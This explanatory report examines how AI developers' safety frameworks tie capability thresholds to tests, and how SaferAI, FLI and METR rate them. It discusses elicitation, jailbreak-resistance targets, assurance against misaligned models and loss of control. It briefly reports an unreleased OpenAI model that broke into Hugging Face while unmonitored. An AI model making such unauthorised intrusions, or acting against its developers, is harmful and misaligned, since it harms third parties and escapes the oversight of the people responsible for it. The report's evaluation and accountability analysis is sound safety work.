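# Independent ratings of how AI developers' safety frameworks tie capability thresholds to tests

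## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the tests that should detect them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or automating attacks on critical infrastructure. Most frameworks handle these risks through capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches them.

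Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These include benchmarks, trials with human participants, and red-team exercises, in which experts try to get a model to give harmful help. Several outside groups now rate or compare the frameworks and the testing behind them. Among other things, they examine whether a company has tied each threshold to a test that could show a model has crossed it.

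### From a voluntary idea to a common practice

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks based on capability thresholds in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later.

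The signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. According to a UK government press release, the frameworks would also state when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company would do to stay below that point. In the most extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to choose its own thresholds, taking advice from home governments and other trusted parties as appropriate, and to publish before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. California and the European Union have since written frameworks and their thresholds into law.

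In a safety framework, a company promises to follow a series of steps, starting from a harm such as a terrorist attack with a known pathogen. Threat modelling, the study of how a model could contribute to that harm, identifies the ability the model would need, which becomes the capability threshold. Evaluations then test whether a given model has that ability. If it does, the company must put safeguards in place before releasing the model, and in some cases before developing it further.

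Companies measure capability because waiting for harm would give them a warning too late. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They link tests to safeguards with an if-then rule. If a measure of risk (a Key Risk Indicator, or KRI) reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards (a Key Control Indicator, or KCI) must reach a matching level. A company whose safeguards cannot reach that level should pause.

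### The parts of a threshold-test link

Between the threshold and the evaluation, a sentence about the world has to become a measurement. The threshold-test link is the stated connection between a threshold and the evaluation, pass mark and decision rule that show whether a model has crossed it. A complete link has six parts:

- the capability described, i.e. what the model can do, for whom, and compared with what that person could do without it;
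- the evaluation named;
- the pass mark, meaning the test result at which the threshold counts as crossed, or as not crossed;
- the conditions and timing of the testing, including elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability;
- the person or body that decides;
- the response that a crossing triggers.

The parts of a safety framework depend on one another. A pass mark of 80% on a biology benchmark has no fixed meaning if the company can choose how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, since a version that refuses half the questions will score badly even if it knows the answers. A firm pass mark also doesn't bind anyone if the person who decides may disregard the result.

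### A worked example: OpenAI's High threshold for biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful case because it touches on all six parts in some form. We discuss the second version, published in April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but it has kept using the framework's levels. Both GPT-6.2 models, launched in November 2026, are rated High for biological and chemical capability (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

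OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's assistance with what a novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

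In OpenAI's threshold, "counterfactual" excludes a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021, even if its answers look alarming. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as newer chatbots become widely available. OpenAI does not state how large a gain must be to count as "meaningful". A novice's chance of success could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, or to 1 in 3, and the model would have helped in both cases.

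The same definition appears as Tier 2 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds examples of what a Tier 2 model provides: information comparable to a conversation with a subject expert, hard for a non-specialist to find, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. The examples make the level easier to picture, but neither they nor the definition include a quantity.

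OpenAI describes two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated and measure proxies for the dangerous ability. Deep dives are slower and check what the automated tests found, e.g. through expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The framework does not name the individual tests; OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for instance, lists ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations behind the High and the Critical assessments. OpenAI can therefore replace tests between models without revising the framework. This keeps the tests current, but an outsider who reads only the framework cannot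 know in advance which results will count.

The framework is least specific about pass marks. Each scalable evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold, but the framework contains none of these scores. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score does not establish that it has. As in medical screening, a high score calls for further examination. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but OpenAI describes it as something it has done and does not make it a rule.

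OpenAI discloses more about its testing conditions. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It says it takes the uncertainty into account but does not state how large a margin it adds.

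OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model before deployment. The framework covers all frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. OpenAI also tests models during development, at a checkpoint it selects, if its forecasts justify one. The framework sets no fixed interval for retesting.

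OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision and may do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework defines these roles fairly clearly, but it has no rule for moving from evidence to verdict. OpenAI writes that the determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself require a finding of High.

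OpenAI does specify the kind of response that finding triggers: security controls at a High standard and, before external release, safeguards against misuse at a High standard. It lists required security practices but gives only examples of misuse safeguards, which it warns against reading as a checklist. OpenAI also sets the test of each safeguard's effectiveness for the particular deployment. It reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer.

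### What a complete link could look like

A complete link for the same threshold might run as follows. It is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented.

The company recruits people with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience in the relevant field. Half use the model, with its refusals removed and the best available tools attached, and half use only tools available in 2021. Everyone attempts a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. The model crosses the threshold if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gain in success rate reaches 15 percentage points. The company runs the trial before release and after any major upgrade. An outside reviewer receives the raw data, and a named officer must announce the result within two weeks and cannot override the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the company cannot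 release it until a red team with 500 hours of access has failed to bypass the safeguards and get usable help.

Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 18 of 100 succeed with it. The measured gain is 8 points, well under the mark. But with groups this small, the interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the threshold counts as crossed. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 13 points, and the model would stay below the threshold. Under this rule, a company with a weak test must therefore either run a larger trial or build safeguards that it may not need.

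Companies have reasons not to write links in this way. Human trials are slow and expensive, and OpenAI says it wants tests that scale partly because it now releases models faster. A harmless substitute task may turn out easier or harder than the real one. A pass mark fixed in a policy can become outdated as testing methods improve, and a company could train its models with the published test in mind. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds for the flexibility they offer while the assessment of frontier risks is still immature. These are good arguments against fixing a number for years, but weaker ones against publishing the current number and explaining each change to it. METR has drafted an illustrative framework in this format, which pairs hazardous capability thresholds with an early warning protocol, an evaluation process and conditions for halting.

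### Specificity, level and compliance

A rating can combine three separate questions: whether the link between threshold and test is specific, whether the threshold is set at the right level, and whether the company follows it.

A reader can judge from the framework's text alone how specifically it links a threshold to a test, but a specific link does not make the threshold safe. If the pass mark in the hypothetical trial were 60 points instead of 15, the link would be just as specific, but a model could make many novices dangerous before anyone had to act.

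Judging whether a threshold is set at the right level requires some view of how much harm is acceptable. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet the biology threshold has the same wording in both. Help that is not enough for an attack on thousands might be enough for one that kills 50, so a threshold set correctly for the larger harm is arguably too high for the smaller. Neither document gives a figure for the highest probability of such an event that OpenAI would accept.

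The text of a framework is not evidence that a company follows it. A recent case is OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Constantin reported that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI had not been monitoring an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first.

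The threshold clearly had consequences here. To judge whether they amounted to the halt that the framework requires, an outsider would need records of which work stopped, when it resumed, and what safeguard standard OpenAI had specified by then. A vaguer commitment would have been easier to keep, and breaches of it would have been harder to detect. This is one reason a good compliance record means little unless the commitment was specific.

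SaferAI's assessment mainly looks at how specific the frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues list among its limitations that they score whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that companies' actual practice may not match their documented commitments. METR also works from the texts, but compares them without scoring them. Two other ratings look at company practices well beyond the frameworks: the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety. They can therefore consider evidence of what companies do, but have less room to examine any one threshold in detail.

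| Rater | What it examines | Scale | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | The text of 12 frameworks, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries | Percentages | 2025 |
| FLI, AI Safety Index | Company safety practices, with frameworks as one part | Letter grades from an expert panel | Summer 2026 |
| METR, *Common Elements* | The text of 12 frameworks, compared element by element | No scores | December 2025 |
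| AI Lab Watch | Company safety practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities | Percentages | Website without numbered editions |

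## Scoring framework texts against fixed criteria: SaferAI

SaferAI scores the text of a safety framework against a fixed list of criteria and gives the result as a percentage. Stelling and colleagues published the method and scores for twelve companies in December 2025, and revised the paper in March 2026. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments and then published a framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework it then scored.

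Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere has the lowest, at 8%, and the median is 18%. No company scored above 28% in the part of the assessment that covers thresholds and how to measure them.

These figures are for frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, the most recent from July 2026. SaferAI also keeps an online tracker of its ratings, so its current scores may differ from those in the paper.

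### What SaferAI reads and how it marks

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), which adapts risk management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark. To score 100%, a company would need to match standard practice in established high-risk industries, which have had decades to develop it. A score of 30% is therefore far below the benchmark, but it does not mean that a company has failed a test others pass.

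SaferAI has changed its rating scale and the evidence it considers. An earlier version of the ratings graded companies out of 5, with grades above 4 indicating strong risk management. Every company was still far from that level, according to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI had moved to percentages and 65 criteria. The first edition, from October 2024, considered everything a company published, including system cards and research papers, but SaferAI now reads only the frameworks.

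Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a system card may only record what a company did once. Larger companies also publish more, so counting every document could favour them. And system cards vary so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that they would be hard to score consistently.

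The choice greatly affects how a framework scores on linking capability thresholds to tests. OpenAI names its biology tests in system cards and keeps its indicative scores out of the framework, so SaferAI gives it no credit for either. Someone who reads the system cards will know more about OpenAI's testing than the score reflects.

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

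- risk identification, which covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk it accepts and which measurements show that it is near the limit;
- risk treatment, which covers its safeguards and its continued testing of models and safeguards;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge a decision, and who audits the result.

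Each criterion has a checklist of what the framework should contain. A company gets 0% for not mentioning the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. The steps are smaller near the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to separate a company that ignores a practice from one that at least mentions it.

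Commitments worded as "we may consider" also score lower than those worded as "we will", because SaferAI reasons that a framework should settle a company's practices before a risk materialises, while outsiders and the company's own staff can still examine them. For some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by committing to outside audits, since an auditor could check what it actually does.

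### From risk tolerance to KRI to KCI

SaferAI's criteria for risk analysis and evaluation form a sequence that starts with the harm a company will accept and ends with a standard for its safeguards. Its example of an ideal risk tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

No one can measure such a probability directly before a model's release, so a company needs a measurable proxy, called a Key Risk Indicator (KRI). For frontier AI, the main KRI is what the model can do, usually expressed as performance on a capability evaluation. SaferAI also looks for indicators outside the model, such as falling costs for attackers trying to draw out its dangerous abilities.

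A Key Control Indicator (KCI) plays the same role for safeguards. In SaferAI's scheme, containment KCIs cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and deployment KCIs cover safeguards against misuse by customers. Assurance KCIs apply where the danger comes from the model's own actions, and set a standard for the evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so.

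As an example with invented figures, suppose that a company accepts a chance of less than 1% a year that its AI model contributes to a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. Using a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how such an attack could happen with estimates for each step, the company concludes that an AI model scoring 60% on a particular hacking benchmark would raise the yearly chance to 10% if attackers could use it freely. If the chance falls in proportion to the share of serious attackers who get past the safeguards, the company has to stop more than 90% of them. To leave a margin, it allows no more than 5% through, which brings the yearly chance down to at most 0.5%.

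The resulting rule has the if-then form that SaferAI looks for. If the model reaches 60% on the benchmark, the company must pause until it can show that at most 5% of serious attackers succeed. The tolerance is the reason 5% is good enough and 20% is not. Without it, a company could still state the 60% and 5% thresholds, but an outsider could not tell whether they kept anyone safe.

SaferAI gives the risk tolerance 35% of the weight in this dimension and the steps that put it into practice 65%. Of the weight for those steps, KRIs and KCIs count for 30% each. Showing that the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance counts for 20%, as does having a policy to halt development when safeguards fall short.

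Under the criterion for qualitative KRIs, a threshold should correspond to the evaluations the company actually performs, leaving as little as possible to discretion. This requirement comes especially close to linking thresholds to tests, but the same mark also reflects whether the company has a KRI for every risk domain, whether risk modelling supports the KRIs, and whether their wording is precise. A score of 50% alone therefore doesn't show whether the company lost marks for a missing test or for something else.

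### From OpenAI's wording to OpenAI's score

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the few in any framework that contains a number. A model reaches it by producing "a generational model improvement" in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. If a step of that size took twenty weeks in 2024, the model would have to achieve it in four.

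SaferAI considers this passage under its criterion for quantitative key risk indicators. For full marks, a company must define at least one numerical threshold for each risk domain and its tolerance, and must be able to measure the indicator before deployment. A company can earn some credit for naming a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark, without saying which score would matter.

Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI stands out for giving some quantitative thresholds, but it scores only 25%. Going by the checklist, this may be because one domain has a figure while the biology threshold depends on the word "meaningful". The self-improvement figure also has weaknesses as a test. People could disagree about whether a model is a generation ahead of the last one, and OpenAI would need several months of faster research before it could say that the pace had lasted. By then the model would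 already have been doing the work the threshold is meant to warn of.

SaferAI then averages the 25% with other scores in several steps. Qualitative and quantitative KRIs each make up 45% of the KRI score, and monitoring of external risk makes up the other 10%. OpenAI scores 50%, 25% and 0% on these, which comes to 33.75%, and SaferAI reports 33%. SaferAI combines this with OpenAI's scores of 32% for KCIs, 25% for justifying its paired thresholds and 50% for its policy on halting, which gives 34% for putting the risk tolerance into practice. OpenAI scores only 16% for the tolerance itself, so its score for the whole dimension is 28%.

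The quantitative KRI criterion accounts for about 2% of the overall score. If OpenAI had put a satisfactory number on every threshold and received full marks on this criterion, its score for risk analysis and evaluation would have risen from 28% to about 34%, but its overall score only from 33% to about 35%. A company could therefore fix the weakest part of how it ties thresholds to tests and barely move in the overall ranking, so anyone interested in thresholds has to look at the scores for individual criteria.

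However, some of the published KRI scores do not match the published marks and weights. Meta's marks of 50%, 0% and 25% on the three criteria should give 25%, but its KRI score is listed as 33%. Naver's marks should give 4.5%, but its score is listed as 15%. The discrepancy is at most about two points in the score for the dimension, and OpenAI would lead either way. Small differences between companies in that column are not worth much attention.

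### Results for risk analysis and evaluation

This is the industry's weakest dimension of the four. Scores run from 5% for Cohere to 28% for OpenAI, with a median of 17%, and ten of the twelve companies score below 22%. The last row of the table shows the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if, on each criterion, it matched the best score any company received.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Qualitative KRIs | Quantitative KRIs | Quantitative deployment KCIs | Paired thresholds justified |
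|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
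| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 39% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 50% |

The frameworks score poorly on risk tolerance. Meta has the highest score, 22%, because it describes a set of catastrophic outcomes for each risk domain, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing comparable for loss of control, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

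No company combines a severity with the probability it would accept. The companies also say almost nothing about how they would choose a tolerance. On seeking outside guidance, Google DeepMind gets 10% for referring to relevant research and information from industry forums, and every other company gets 0%.

Companies do better at describing dangerous capabilities in words. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta lead on qualitative KRIs with 50% each, and Stelling and colleagues credit them for setting tiers of capability that trigger different responses. Google DeepMind gets 25%, partly because most of its risk domains have a single critical level. Scoring this is reasonable, since a company with tiers can respond before a model becomes extremely dangerous. But tiers have little to do with testing, and an outsider would learn more from one level with a clear test than from two without one.

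Meta describes one dangerous scenario well but does not specify a test for it. In the scenario, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta lists the abilities this would take, including reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises with a hidden target) at a professional level. It does not say which challenges it would use or how many a model would have to solve, and SaferAI gives it 0% for quantitative KRIs.

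Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less on that criterion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and the much smaller developer Magic share the top score of 25%. Most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without giving a quantity (uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model). Ten companies score 10% or less on watching for changes in the outside world that would make the same model more dangerous. Google DeepMind scores 50% for considering information such as its own progress in speeding up AI research.

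Quantitative targets are just as rare for safeguards. No company exceeds 10% on quantitative deployment KCIs, and ten get 0%. As an example of such a target, SaferAI suggests requiring that attempts to bypass the safeguards (jailbreaks) succeed less than 1% of the time. OpenAI leads on qualitative deployment KCIs with 75%, because it sets out separate aims for resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use and restricting access to vetted users. It does not specify how often these safeguards may fail.

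Security against theft of the model is a partial exception. Google DeepMind gets 50% for quantitative containment KCIs because it refers to the security levels developed by RAND, a research organisation, which describe protection against increasingly capable attackers. Google DeepMind also explains why a given capability calls for a given level. G42 gets 90% for qualitative containment KCIs. OpenAI lists many security practices but gets 10% because it does not state what would make containment sufficient. Throughout the assessment, SaferAI distinguishes between listing measures and setting a standard those measures must meet.

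Assurance KCIs are mostly missing, and eight companies score 0%. OpenAI scores highest, at 50%, for listing five conditions that a safeguard against a misaligned model could satisfy, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues point out that these conditions describe how the model should behave but do not give a measurable threshold.

No company scores above 50% for showing that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, and six score 10% or less. Google DeepMind scores 50%, again for its reasoning about security levels. SaferAI marks companies down if they judge their safeguards by what competitors do. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It argued that "the incremental increase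 in risk attributable to us would be small". That may be true, but it sets no upper limit on the total risk, which a risk tolerance is supposed to do.

The criterion is also the hardest to satisfy. A company needs a risk tolerance that includes a probability and a credible way to estimate how far its safeguards reduce that probability. Researchers still disagree about how to do this, so a low mark partly reflects the state of the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions, compares two leading approaches and uses a workshop with 22 experts to draw up an agenda of open questions. Some of the people behind SaferAI's criteria co-wrote the paper.

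The last step is a commitment to stop, on which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI score highest, at 50% each. OpenAI says it will halt development at its Critical level, but does not say when it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it finds a risk material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues call this heavily hedged, so it is odd that xAI scores the same as OpenAI under a method that penalises discretionary wording.

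### Six parts of a link, three dimensions

SaferAI assesses only some parts of the link between thresholds and tests under risk analysis and evaluation. It assesses the conditions and timing of testing under risk treatment, and the decision-makers under risk governance. Reading the most relevant criteria together gives a better picture of the link than any of SaferAI's combined scores.

| Part of the link | Closest SaferAI criterion | OpenAI | Median | Highest |
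|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability described | Qualitative KRI thresholds | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Evaluation named | None of its own | – | – | – |
| Pass mark | Quantitative KRI thresholds | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Conditions | Elicitation that matches what attackers could do | 90% | 37.5% | 90% |
| Timing | Evaluation frequency | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Decision-maker | Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
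| Response | Quantitative deployment KCIs | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Response | Policy to halt development | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Companies disclose the most about procedure. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, and some describe their testing methods well. OpenAI scores 90% for elicitation, the highest mark of any company, but 25% for quantitative KRIs. It explains in detail how hard it will push a model during testing, but not which result would lead it to act.

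Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets 90% for evaluation frequency because it promises to test every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. But it gets 0% for both quantitative KRIs and elicitation, because it doesn't say what test result would matter or how thorough the tests will be. Anthropic, the only company that sets intervals by both time and computing power, gets 100% for frequency. OpenAI gets 0%, which is consistent with its framework setting no fixed interval for retesting.

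Outside checks make it easier to trust a developer's finding that its model has not reached a capability threshold, but these checks are weak at all twelve companies. No company scores above 25% for letting independent experts review its evaluation methods. Anthropic scores highest for having outsiders replicate its evaluations, at 50%, but such arrangements remain at the companies' discretion. No company promises to let external evaluators write their reports without interference, and all twelve score 0% on that criterion.

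### The peer ceiling

SaferAI uses the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching its best peer on each criterion, to answer the objection that its benchmark requires more than any AI company could currently commit to. For key risk indicators (KRIs), such a company would score 50% for qualitative thresholds (matching Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta), 25% for quantitative thresholds (matching four companies), and 50% for external risks (matching Google DeepMind). Its combined KRI score would be just under 39%.

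The peer ceiling for the whole assessment is 54%, three times the median. Each commitment that counts towards it has already been published by at least one company, so Stelling and colleagues infer that low scores could reflect companies' choices more than what is feasible. They add that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

Stelling and colleagues group Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the leaders in model capabilities. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside this group. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. But a company may also find it easier to write an ambitious policy about dangerous models when its own models are further from being dangerous and it won't have to act on the policy soon.

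The ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 39%, the lowest of the four dimensions. The ceiling for risk governance is 75%, but the median score is only 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted governance practices that already exist elsewhere, such as the risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had. Risk analysis may need new methods, because mature ones might not exist.

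This explanation is convincing for the risk tolerance and the justification of paired thresholds, but less so for pass marks. OpenAI already chooses indicative scores for its automated tests before it runs them. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version. Both companies could evidently write down a number, whether or not it was a good one. The 25% ceiling for quantitative KRIs measures how much the most committed companies were willing to put in a binding document.

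The ceiling can also fall when a company withdraws a commitment. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance. The later paper, using closely matching criteria, gives xAI 13% and puts the industry-wide ceiling at 23%. A peer ceiling records the best wording in force at one time, so it is not an estimate of what companies could achieve.

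### What a score for the text can show

A score based only on a framework's text can show how well an outsider could predict the company's decisions from its published commitments. Anyone can check the evidence, which is an advantage over ratings that depend on private information. The frameworks are public, and SaferAI publishes more than 100,000 words of reasons for its marks, with quotations and suggested improvements. If SaferAI says that a framework contains no numerical threshold for biology, a reader can open the framework and look for one.

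A developer with strict internal rules but a short public policy will score worse than its practices deserve, and one that ignores its detailed policy will score better. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on the model and its testing) although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They argue that companies should document their internal practices publicly, and that a low score therefore means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That seems a fair judgement of the document, but a company that scores 20% is not necessarily running twice the risk of one that scores 40%.

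SaferAI's other main caveat is that it scores whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. This applies to audits as well as thresholds. A company can get credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. SaferAI would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work to detect such problems.

SaferAI's own example of a deployment KCI, a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, is specific and measurable. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The rule would satisfy a criterion about quantitative KCIs even though it might offer almost no protection. How much it offers depends on how many attempts the company allows before it blocks an account and how much harm one success could do.

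The criterion on justifying paired thresholds comes closest to catching this kind of error. A company explaining how the 1% keeps risk within its tolerance would have to address repeated attempts. But SaferAI scores whether the company has given a justification with the right elements, and an outsider would still need data to check whether the argument is correct.

How much the low scores matter depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Vague thresholds may be appropriate for learning while the science is still developing, since a rigid rule could force a company to act on a bad test. The researchers conclude that the current texts suit learning better than accountability.

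Legislators increasingly hold companies accountable for following their own frameworks. California's SB-53 makes companies liable for fines of up to $1 million each time they violate a commitment in their published frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to avoid precise ones, since a regulator can more easily prove that a company missed a stated pass mark than that it broke a vague promise.

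## Grades from an expert panel: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents, since the text of a framework cannot show how thoroughly a company tests its models. Seven outside experts use their own judgement to give each company letter grades, whereas SaferAI uses a fixed checklist. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. FLI's home page still listed it as the current index at the start of December.

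No company earned more than a C+ overall. The index has no separate grade for capability thresholds, which count toward a broader grade for safety frameworks. The evidence sheets that FLI prepared for the experts are more informative about thresholds. In the sheet on OpenAI's framework, FLI found no clear mapping from the company's levels of dangerous capability to specific tests.

### How a company gets its grade

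FLI published the first edition, which covered six companies, in November 2024, and two more in July and December 2025. For the fourth edition, FLI chose companies based on their models' ranks on the Arena leaderboard on April 11, 2026 and their continued investment in frontier models. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral.

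The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Each indicator is a heading under which FLI collects facts about each company, not a score.

FLI gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public material such as system cards, company policies, research papers and news reports. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Five answered, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI cannot check individual claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. Because of the June cut-off, the grades predate OpenAI's decision to designate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

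The panel includes the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. It also includes Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford and joined for this edition. FLI assigned reviewers domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. In each assigned domain, a reviewer reads the evidence and gives every company one letter grade. FLI describes what each letter means so that reviewers judge companies against a standard rather than against each other. It doesn't weight the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter most.

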